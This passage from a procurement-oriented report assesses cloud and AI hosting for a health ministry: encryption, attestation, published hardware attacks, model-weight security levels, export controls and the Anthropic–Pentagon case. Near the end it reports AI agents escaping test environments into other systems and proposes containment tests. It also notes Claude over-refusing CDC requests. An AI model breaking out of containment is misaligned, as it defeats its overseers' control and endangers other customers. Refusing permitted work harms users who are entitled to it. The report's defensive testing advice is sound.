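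Even a good investigation may finish too late to inform a particular tender. The Korean audit took almost a year, and the American board reported about nine months after the State Department raised the alarm. The ministry can ask each bidder to share, in confidence, its internal reports on its three worst recent incidents. If a bidder of any size says it has had none, the ministry should ask how it detects incidents.

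## Tests of encryption and hardware attestation

If Bidder B cannot read the patient records, the health ministry has less reason to care who owns B or which incidents it has concealed. Cloud companies and chip makers sell much of their encryption by arguing that technical controls can replace trust in the provider. This argument is strong for stored data but much weaker when the provider's computers must process the data.

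### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Data at rest is stored on a disk or in a backup, and encrypting it protects the ministry if someone steals the disk. Data in transit is crossing a network. Encryption stops anyone who taps the cable from reading it, but this protection normally ends at the provider's server, which decrypts what arrives. Data in use is in a computer's memory while a program works on it, and ordinary programs need it in readable form.

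Bidders often advertise encryption "at rest and in transit". This encryption is worth having, but it doesn't cover data in use, and the ministry can't tell from the advertisement who holds the keys.

### How customer-held keys work

Suppose the ministry wants to keep ten years of old X-rays on B's storage service, using keys that B never sees.

1. A tamper-resistant device in the ministry's own building creates a master key, which never leaves the device.
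2. For each X-ray, the ministry's software creates a new data key and encrypts the file with it.
3. The device encrypts the data key with the master key.
4. The ministry uploads the encrypted file and the encrypted data key, and deletes the readable data key.
5. To open the file, the ministry downloads both, has its device decrypt the data key, and decrypts the X-ray on its own computer.

A court could order B to hand over everything it has and still get nothing readable. B would know only details such as the size of the files and when the ministry opened them.

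If the ministry wants B's servers to search the X-rays or train the diagnostic model on them, its device must decrypt the data keys and send them to B. The keys and images are then readable in the memory of B's machines. The ministry can refuse later requests for keys, and its device logs each request in a record that B can't edit. But the log records only key requests, so it wouldn't show whether B copied an image afterwards.

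Providers sell several arrangements under similar names, so the ministry should ask where the key is at each moment.

| Arrangement | Where the key is | When the provider could read the data |
|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed keys | With the provider | At any time |
| "Customer-managed" keys in the provider's key service | On the provider's equipment, under rules the customer sets | At any time, if it overrides the rules |
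| External key service | With the customer, who releases data keys for each job | While a job runs, or later if it keeps a copy |
| Encryption before upload | Only with the customer | Never, unless the encryption fails |
| Confidential computing | Released into a protected area of the provider's machine | Only by defeating the hardware or software protection |

The ministry can test a bidder's claims with dummy files. If the ministry withdraws its encryption keys and the bidder's search function still finds words in the documents, the bidder has kept a readable copy or an index. If the bidder's support desk can restore the files after the ministry has destroyed every copy of its keys, the bidder could read them all along.

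### The Data Protection Board's answer

After the Schrems II judgment, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021) issued recommendations that cover both storing and processing personal data sent to a country whose surveillance powers, in practice, go beyond what is necessary and proportionate.

For storage, the Board accepts encryption as an effective protection under strict conditions. The sender must encrypt the data before transferring it, with an algorithm that the receiving country's authorities cannot break for as long as the data must stay confidential. The software must implement the algorithm correctly. Only the sender, or someone it trusts in Europe or in a country with equivalent protection, may control the keys.

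The Board is "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" that would prevent the excessive access when a cloud provider needs readable data to do its work. Encryption at rest and in transit does not change this if the provider has the keys. The Board adds that a demand under section 702 may also cover the keys.

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework currently spares companies this assessment when they send data to certified American firms, but the technical reasoning still applies.

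The Board describes two ways to process data without showing it to the provider. The ministry could replace names with codes and keep the list of codes at home. This qualifies only if nobody could identify a patient by combining the coded records with other information, and the Board warns that physical or genetic details can identify people without a name. Blood test results might meet that condition, but a genome would be much harder to disguise. The ministry could also split the data between independent companies in different countries, so that no single company can reconstruct it. That may suit simple statistics, but it adds so much computing and communication that it is probably impractical for training a large model.

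The Board also accepted that new technology might let a provider process data without being able to read it. Confidential computing is the main candidate, though the 2021 recommendations do not list it among the effective measures.

### Attestation step by step

Confidential computing is meant to let B's machines process unencrypted data without B being able to see it. The ministry uses attestation to check this remotely before it releases a key.

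1. **The protected area.** B's server starts a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with a key held inside the chip. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine in this way, while Intel's older SGX protects part of one program. The software B uses to run the server could normally read everything on it, but here it sees only scrambled data.
2. **The measurement.** The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software that starts in the protected area. Changing even one character of that software changes the fingerprint.
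3. **The signed report.** The ministry sends a random number. The chip puts it in a report with the fingerprint and its own firmware version, and signs the report with a secret key. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
4. **The check.** The ministry traces the signature back to a certificate from the chip maker, which shows that the chip is genuine. It also checks that the firmware is current and that the fingerprint is the one it expected.
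5. **The release of keys.** If everything matches, the ministry's key server sends the data key, locked so that only the protected area can open it. The X-rays become readable there and, if the hardware works as promised, nowhere else on B's machines.

A matching fingerprint shows which software started, but not whether that software is safe. If the approved program writes patients' names to an ordinary log file, the attestation will still succeed. The ministry also has to know which fingerprint to expect, so it must compile the software itself or trust someone who did. The inspectors at Huawei's evaluation centre had a similar problem when they could not reproduce the program that ran in British networks.

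The ministry should run the checking service and the key server itself or give them to an unrelated company. Some providers will run both, which is convenient, but the ministry would then be relying on B to report honestly on its own systems. Once both are independent of B, the ministry can change one character in the program, confirm that the key server refuses to release the key, and repeat the test with outdated firmware.

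### AI chips

Most of the computing for an AI model happens on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. If only the ordinary processor were protected, the X-rays would be exposed as soon as they reached the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 GPU gained a confidential mode in 2023, according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk. This mode encrypts the traffic between the GPU and the ordinary processor and blocks outside access to the GPU's memory. The GPU signs its own report, which the ministry checks against a certificate from NVIDIA.

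The ministry therefore has reports from two manufacturers and must also confirm that both chips are working together on its job. Software in the processor's protected area usually makes that link. If the processor's report is false, a genuine GPU report may describe a chip in another building.

Training on hundreds of GPUs requires more checks, because every chip that handles the patient data or the model's weights needs protection, and the connections between chips do too.

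### Who the ministry still has to trust

Attestation moves much of the ministry's trust from B to the chip maker, which designs the protection and controls the certificates. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. A dishonest chip maker, or one under a secret order, could in principle certify a chip that leaks. The risk is the same if Bidder A uses these chips, and CADA would not cover it because Annex II excludes hardware.

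The ministry must also trust whoever writes the chip's firmware, usually its manufacturer. In February 2025, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors check the signature on microcode, the low-level instructions that control a chip. As Unmitigated Risk notes, an attacker could use the weakness to load malicious microcode beneath SEV-SNP. This could have exposed even a customer that had chosen its own software perfectly.

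The third party is whoever physically controls the machine, which in a cloud is the provider or the landlord of its data center. Researchers showed in 2025 how much physical control matters.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In the autumn of 2025, academic teams published three attacks on protected memory. All three required physical access to the server.

| Attack | Systems affected | Cost of equipment | What it exposed |
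|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Protected memory, which the team could read and, on Intel's SGX, also change |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | At most about $1,000 | Protected data, including the keys that sign attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD confidential machine |

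Researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities developed Battering RAM, which KU Leuven says requires only "limited physical access to a server's motherboard". WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the equipment for WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy.

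TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign reports for unprotected software. They also passed NVIDIA's check with a report from a different computer's GPU while their own workload ran unprotected. A customer following the five steps above would have seen a valid signature, current firmware and the right fingerprint, and would have released its keys.

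The chip makers did not dispute the results. Intel (2025) responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by saying that its memory encryption is not meant to stop such attacks and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It said a feature on some newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel took the same position on TEE.fail (*TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope and plans no fix (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

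An auditor who compares B's servers with a list of published CVEs would not find the Intel weakness, because Intel did not issue a CVE for it. B could have installed every available patch and still be vulnerable.

The weakness comes from Intel's decision to use weaker memory encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier version for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel has indicated that it can't repair current processors with a microcode update, so the problem will last as long as those servers do.

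*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same feature of memory encryption. It proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they hold, so that customers can tell a server in a guarded data centre from one kept somewhere unguarded. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which is more worrying for cloud customers, reports a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. Someone with that secret could presumably sign reports showing newer firmware than the chip really runs. Milan is an older generation, so the ministry should ask which chips its contract covers. The paper also cites at least seven other attacks on AMD's protection, which suggests that buyers should expect more.

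### When the provider is the suspect

Chip makers can reasonably exclude physical attacks if the customer is worried about outsiders. A cloud data centre has guards, cameras and locked cages, and *TEE Anchor* notes that machines there resist such attacks better. But the guards work for the provider, so they don't help if the ministry is worried that B's American parent will secretly order B to copy the records. B can send its own engineer to the server. According to Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which would be hard for a burglar to get but not for the company that runs the server.

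The researchers similarly advise that customers "must ensure they trust their cloud". Intel tells customers to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected, and says platform owners can use certificates to show which machines are theirs. Such certificates, or an approved list of individual chips, would stop someone with a stolen key from posing as B, but they can't show that B is honest.

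Confidential computing is still useful against other threats. The engineers in China who maintained American military systems could not have attached a device to a server from their desks. An intruder in B's network, or a curious administrator, would find the X-rays much harder to read. It also helps against compelled access. A warrant for a file the provider can open is routine, but an order to attack its own hardware would be very unusual, and B would have much better grounds to fight it. Carrying out such an order would also involve more people, which makes secrecy harder.

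Attestation makes access harder for a determined home government, but it cannot justify a guarantee. An auditor who reads CADA's level 2 strictly should not accept attestation alone from a foreign-controlled provider. Someone other than B would have to control who enters the room, perhaps with domestic staff who answer to the ministry. The ministry would then still have to judge whether people and companies can be trusted.

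### How long the encryption will last

Encrypting records before upload keeps the host from reading them, but only as long as the algorithm remains unbroken. An intelligence agency can copy encrypted files now and keep them until it can decrypt them. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order of June 2026, gives this as a reason for federal agencies to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to resist future quantum computers.

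The EDPB concludes that encryption is effective only if decrypting the data later would no longer infringe people's rights. A child's medical record may be sensitive for 70 years. If the ministry needs four years to replace an algorithm, the last records it encrypts with the old one must stay secret for 70 years after that. The old algorithm would therefore have to remain unbroken for 74 years from today, which nobody can promise for any algorithm.

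On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI came forward in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the systems' underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms in the statement and are withholding their methods.

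Those standards replace public-key algorithms, which let strangers agree on a key or check a signature, so the advice to switch to them suggests that the affected algorithms are of this kind. Files that the ministry encrypts with ordinary secret keys may therefore be safer than the connections it uses to send them, but it would be unwise to base a plan on that guess.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. His assessment should reassure bank customers more than a ministry that holds its own keys to keep out foreign intelligence services.

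The two companies told the US government about the weaknesses, and it told Britain through classified channels. Most of the world's ministries still don't know which algorithms to worry about. The hyperscalers' home government therefore knows more about the weak points in their customers' encryption than the customers do. CADA's criterion on reporting software flaws to a state would not cover this disclosure, because the criterion concerns legal duties and the companies do not describe their report as compulsory.

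There is a decent case for the secrecy, since naming an algorithm would help attackers before most organisations could replace it. But in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the lack of solid information is causing panic and expensive decisions, and that independent cryptographers should be briefed and free to speak. He also cites a Reuters report that the National Security Agency (NSA) has halted AI cryptography research at the labs. If the halt lasts, buyers will lose some of their best evidence, because people trust an algorithm when serious attempts to break it have failed.

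### What to ask about replacing algorithms

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were among eight companies that backed a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The statement contains no dates, so the ministry should ask B for a date. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. The discovery has not changed Britain's timetable, which sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

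New algorithms can fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was affected. At the end of November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, unrelated to the December weaknesses, on the standards meant to replace today's encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore treats the ability to change algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness. The ministry can test this by asking each bidder to replace the algorithm on a trial system and timing the change.

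Replacing an encryption algorithm does not protect copies that someone has already taken. The safest course is to keep the most sensitive records, even encrypted ones, off networks that a foreign agency can tap.

Attestation will be harder to update than most software. Its reports depend on digital signatures, and an attacker who could forge them could produce a false report without accessing a server. NSA (2026) warns that firmware signature algorithms and hardware security functions may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, and that some equipment may need replacing. A ministry that signs a ten-year contract for confidential computing should ask which signature algorithm the chips use and who pays if the chips must be replaced.

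### Keys do not keep a service running

None of these controls would have kept Karim Khan's mailbox open, since a provider can close an account without reading its contents. If B stops the service, the ministry can no longer download the X-rays, even though it still holds the decryption keys.

Holding its own keys can make a ministry more likely to lose access to its data. If a fire destroys the ministry's only key device, its records become permanently unreadable, even if B's storage still works. An external key service has to be running whenever B's servers need a data key, so a power cut at the ministry could stop a hospital system in another city.

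Confidential computing adds another company that could interrupt the service, the chip maker. The ministry needs current certificates and revocation lists from it, and stored copies eventually expire. If an export ban stopped Intel or NVIDIA from supplying new ones, a strict key server would begin to refuse keys to machines that were still running normally, including Bidder A's. The ministry can find out how long it would have by cutting a test system off from the chip maker's servers and waiting for the first refusal. It should also decide beforehand who may tell the key server to accept an expired certificate, because in a crisis that person will have to choose whether to weaken the attestation check to keep a hospital running.

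## What hosting AI training adds to the criteria

The health ministry's X-ray archive and its diagnostic model could need different protection even if they were in the same building. Most of the archive's millions of separate files matter only to the patients concerned, whereas a model's weights contain the result of the whole training run, and a stolen copy is cheap to use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

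Model weights are expensive to produce but can be copied quickly. Those of the largest models take up terabytes, and two terabytes would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. The ministry's model would be much smaller and would interest fewer thieves, but it might have memorised details of individual patients, so a leak of its weights could also expose patient records.

A long training run is also hard to move, even with a perfect backup. The new provider would need a similar number of available chips, wired together in a similar way, and other customers may have reserved them months ahead. The US government controls exports of the best chips, so a data centre abroad may have no quick way to add more.

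### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It then defined five security levels based on the attacker each should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What it should usually withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Two-factor login, a commercial cloud's data centre |
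| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Tight control of who can use the weights, software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

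The hardware limit at SL4 caps how fast data can leave the machines holding a model, which slows theft because the file is large. At one megabit a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought it would do severe harm and achieve little.

They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the highest levels. Some considered the SL3 measures enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND therefore offers the levels as a rough guide, not a compliance regime. If Bidder B advertises an "SL4 data centre", the ministry should ask who made that judgement and on what evidence.

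An ordinary certificate is not enough to show that a provider can be trusted to host AI training. Compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the older American audit programme, is only one item on RAND's long list for Security Level 4 (SL4). Confidential computing is another, but the 2025 attacks showed that it gives little assurance when the host itself may be the attacker.

The ministry probably doesn't need SL5 for a model that reads X-rays. SL3 seems a more sensible target, because it covers threats from criminals and insiders. A company training one of the world's most capable models has much more reason to aim for the higher levels, though RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible".

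### Where security stood in 2026

Outsiders can learn little about how well developers protect their weights. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says some researchers still kept weights on laptops, which would fail even SL2. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced protections against criminal groups and most insiders, including early limits on outgoing data, but it did not claim it could stop sophisticated state attackers. By the company's own account, these protections are roughly at SL3.

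Several groups are turning the levels into standards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and aims for protection against nation states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a data centre's owner must plan these years ahead. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people are involved in the wider effort, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators. These decision-makers know the practical limits, but some of their companies would have to pay for whatever the standard requires.

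Speakers at a US government workshop in July presented the SL5 standard, a separate RAND standard for SL3 and a federal framework for AI data centres (agenda in NIST, 2026). The same month, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) set out a first public draft of NIST's own recommendations. None of these is yet a certificate that a host could show the ministry.

Existing data centre standards fit AI badly in some respects. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that monitoring methods from ordinary office systems may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster. Stopping a suspicious job also wastes expensive computing time, so a host might hesitate to do it during an intrusion. The ministry should therefore settle in the contract who can order a halt and who pays for the lost hours.

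A host's staff could steal the methods behind a model as well as its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain them. A person could pass on some of these methods in a short conversation or learn them from a glimpse of a screen, and no limit on outgoing data would prevent that.

### What the United States has asked of foreign data centres

When a provider hosts AI chips, both the customer and the US Commerce Department judge whether it can be trusted. The department does so before it allows American technology to be exported, and its main worry is that China will get the chips or be able to use them.

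In autumn 2024, the department opened its validated end-user programme to data centres. A company that passed a review could import controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 replaced this with a much larger system.

| Test | 2024 programme | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Applicant discloses its owners | Widest permission only for companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories |
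| Security | Plans for guarding buildings and networks, open to US inspection | FedRAMP High or similar standards |
| Customers | List of current and likely customers | Procedures to keep out barred users |
| Chip location | Approved sites only | For the widest permission, at least 75% of a company's AI computing in the United States and the allied group, and at most 7% in any one other country |

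The Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups by their access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies could buy freely, countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and all others faced limits. Companies without special status in a middle-group country could together import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, were in this group. The rule also covered exports of the weights of the largest closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

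Nvidia and several governments objected to the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The department argued that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

That left the licensing rules of October 2023, which require exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to the Gulf states, a number of other countries, and any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Exports to most EU countries otherwise need no licence. Licences are confidential, so a customer can no longer look up the tests that a Gulf data centre had to pass. The customer has to ask the host for the licence conditions, and the host may not be free to answer fully.

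The controls also deal mainly with where a chip goes, and much less with who rents it. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Shenzhen University used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, and that this became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. By spring 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and the Senate was considering it.

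### Microsoft, G42 and the Gulf approvals

The most closely watched case began in April 2024, when Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. G42 had worked with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and American officials had pressed it to cut those ties.

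Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the two companies signed an assurance agreement developed with the American and Emirati governments. The agreement covers security, customer checks and compliance with American export law, but its text is not public. Reuters reported that Microsoft could impose financial penalties for a breach and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft would then not have to sue in an Emirati court, but a penalty would not undo the copying of a model.

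In July 2024, the Republican chairmen of two House committees asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's links with China before advanced technology went to the company. Smith's defence was that countries like the Emirates will build AI with somebody's technology, and that American suppliers can attach conditions that Chinese ones would not.

Approvals grew quickly after that. By Microsoft's account, its licences under President Biden let it bring the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips to the Emirates, and in September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 itself and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

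The second step was larger than it looks from the number of chips. A GB300 is at least seven times as fast as an A100 on a common measure, so G42's allowance alone is equivalent to roughly 250,000 A100s. An export count is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know the type of chip.

The November approvals also changed who was answerable. Microsoft runs its own machines in the Emirates and has a worldwide business to lose if it breaks American rules. G42 and Humain are close to their governments and might find it hard to refuse them. The US could still threaten to withhold future chips from a company that plans to expand, but that threat weakens once the company has the chips it needs.

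A ministry that wants to rent computing in the Gulf can take an American export licence as evidence that the US government thinks the chips are unlikely to reach China. The US government was not assessing whether the Emirati government could read a foreign customer's patient records. The licence also does not protect a site from drone strikes like those that hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

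### Counting chips and timing signals

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, answered worries about chip smuggling from the Gulf by saying that server racks are huge and an inspector can go and count them. He had a point. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so 35,000 of them fill about 486 racks, which two people could count in a morning.

Chips are harder to count than the racks that hold them. A careful inspector would take serial numbers from the manufacturer's shipping records, pick 300 at random and ask the host to produce those exact chips. If 1% of the chips were missing, the inspector would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% were missing, the chance would fall to 26%. Picking from the chips on site would be a much weaker test, because the sample could never include a missing chip.

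Large-scale smuggling has happened elsewhere. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Many of these chips would never have been in a large, known data centre, so inspections of Gulf campuses would not have found them.

Between visits, software could check where a chip is by timing a signal. A trusted server nearby sends the chip a random number, as in attestation, and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

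Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Abu Dhabi gets a chip's answer in 12 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,200 kilometres away. It cannot be in China, whose nearest point is about 2,400 kilometres away, but it could be in Iran, whose coast is under 300 kilometres away. The answer would have to arrive in two or three milliseconds to rule out Iran, and the chip might need that long just to sign it.

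Winding cables, busy networks and slow signing all make a chip seem farther away than it is, so an honest host can fail the check. A smuggler needs the chip to seem closer than it is, but no signal can travel faster than light. Light travels about 50% faster through air than through fibre, however, so a smuggler using a chain of radio links could keep a chip farther away than the formula allows. At that speed, the limit in the example becomes 1,800 kilometres, which still excludes China.

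A key stolen from the chip would do far more damage, because another computer in Abu Dhabi could use it to answer for the chip while the chip is in Shenzhen. TEE.fail showed that comparable keys can be extracted from Intel's processors with cheap equipment, and a smuggler has the physical access that such an attack requires.

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind. An optional check is mostly useful to hosts who want to prove their honesty. A compulsory check would conflict with high security, because a chip on the completely isolated network that SL5 requires could not answer an outside server. Neither a count nor a location check would have revealed that Shenzhen University was renting chips, because those chips were where Amazon said they were.

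### Who controls a model after installation

If a ministry hosts a model that another company trained, it needs to know whether that company can still change the model or switch it off. American courts have examined this question in unusual detail because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Anthropic's contracts let the Pentagon use Claude models for most national security work, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

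The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in one operation. Anthropic says this was a misunderstanding.

The factual record favours Anthropic on remote control. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what users type. The model does not change by itself, and to update it Anthropic has to train a new version, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. Anthropic has no technical means to enforce the contract limits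 on the installed model, so they are only promises by the customer.

In that 27 August ruling, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also noted that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She set aside the designation made under one procurement law but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

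A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, 2–1, on 25 September under a different and broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The lack of a kill switch did not settle the matter either, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot use old versions indefinitely. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

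Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate and deceptive sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her and warns that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, and its members would face that pressure. Thayer (2026) defends the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system.

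Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

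The majority's remark about new versions describes a real dependence, however the courts rule on the law. But it applies to every company that sells a closed model, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between them. Anthropic's contract set it apart. A health ministry might well accept a ban on autonomous weapons, but it should look for restrictions that affect its own work.

A ministry should also test for restrictions that come from a model's training. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. A ministry that studies dangerous infections could easily have the same difficulty. It could keep a few hundred typical requests and run them on each new version before switching. This should reveal changes in what the model refuses,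 but would be much less likely to reveal behaviour that someone had hidden on purpose.

The risk of a cut-off depends heavily on where the model runs. Anthropic could switch off two models for everyone in June 2026 because customers used them as a service. An installed copy like the Pentagon's would have kept working. Certification did not cover any of this. Claude received its FedRAMP High authorisation in June 2025, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, all while the disputed restrictions were in place.

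### Keeping AI agents inside

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. In 2026, developers disclosed that agents had left their test environments and entered other systems. A host therefore has to consider that a customer's program might try to break out, even when the customer means no harm. This also matters to the host's other customers, whose systems may be running in the same building.

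Measures that protect model weights only partly help contain an AI agent. An isolated network blocks the agent from getting out as well as thieves from getting in. Limiting outgoing data is much less useful for containment, because a connection that would take 185 days to leak a large model could send a stolen password in under a millisecond.

The ministry can test containment by running a harmless program in the test environment. The program would try to reach an outside address, look for passwords left in files and contact other customers' machines. The ministry would record which attempts succeeded and how long the host took to notice and stop the program. It should repeat the test after big changes to the network, because one forgotten connection could break containment.

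The customer usually decides which tools and passwords an agent gets, while the host controls the network around it, so each may assume that the other is monitoring it. The contract should state who monitors the agent, who may stop it and how soon the host must warn its other customers.

Good containment requires the customer to give up some privacy and control. Confidential computing is meant to keep the host from seeing what an agent is doing, which makes the agent harder to monitor. A host that can stop an agent within seconds can also stop the ministry's training run. One compromise is to let the host block network traffic at once but require the ministry's consent to shut down the machines, except in an emergency.

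### The hardware that CADA leaves out

CADA's criteria for assurance levels cover software but not hardware, and this gap matters more for training than for most other work. RAND says hosts at SL4 should use only devices with audited source code. At SL5, the hardware should come from the organisation itself or from an extremely reliable source. A provider could reach CADA's level 4 without any check on its devices' source code or where its hardware came from.

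Its auditor would also not need to ask whether the chips came with conditions. An American export licence may restrict who can use them or where the owner can move them. The Diffusion Rule showed how fast the rules can change, even for a country that needs no licence today. Under that rule, a level 4 provider in Warsaw with no foreign owner would have been subject to an American limit on Poland's chip imports.

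An auditor might judge a chip location check differently depending on whether it runs in software or is built into the chip. From level 2, CADA requires providers to block remote features in foreign software that could disrupt a service. Software that only reports a chip's location might be acceptable, but software that disables the chip after a failed check should not be. If the manufacturer built that disabling function into the chip, the auditor might treat it as hardware and ignore it.

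One of the research goals in Annex I of the proposal before the European Parliament is to build AI servers with semiconductors designed and made in the EU. That may help in the long run, but it gives a ministry nothing to check in a tender now.

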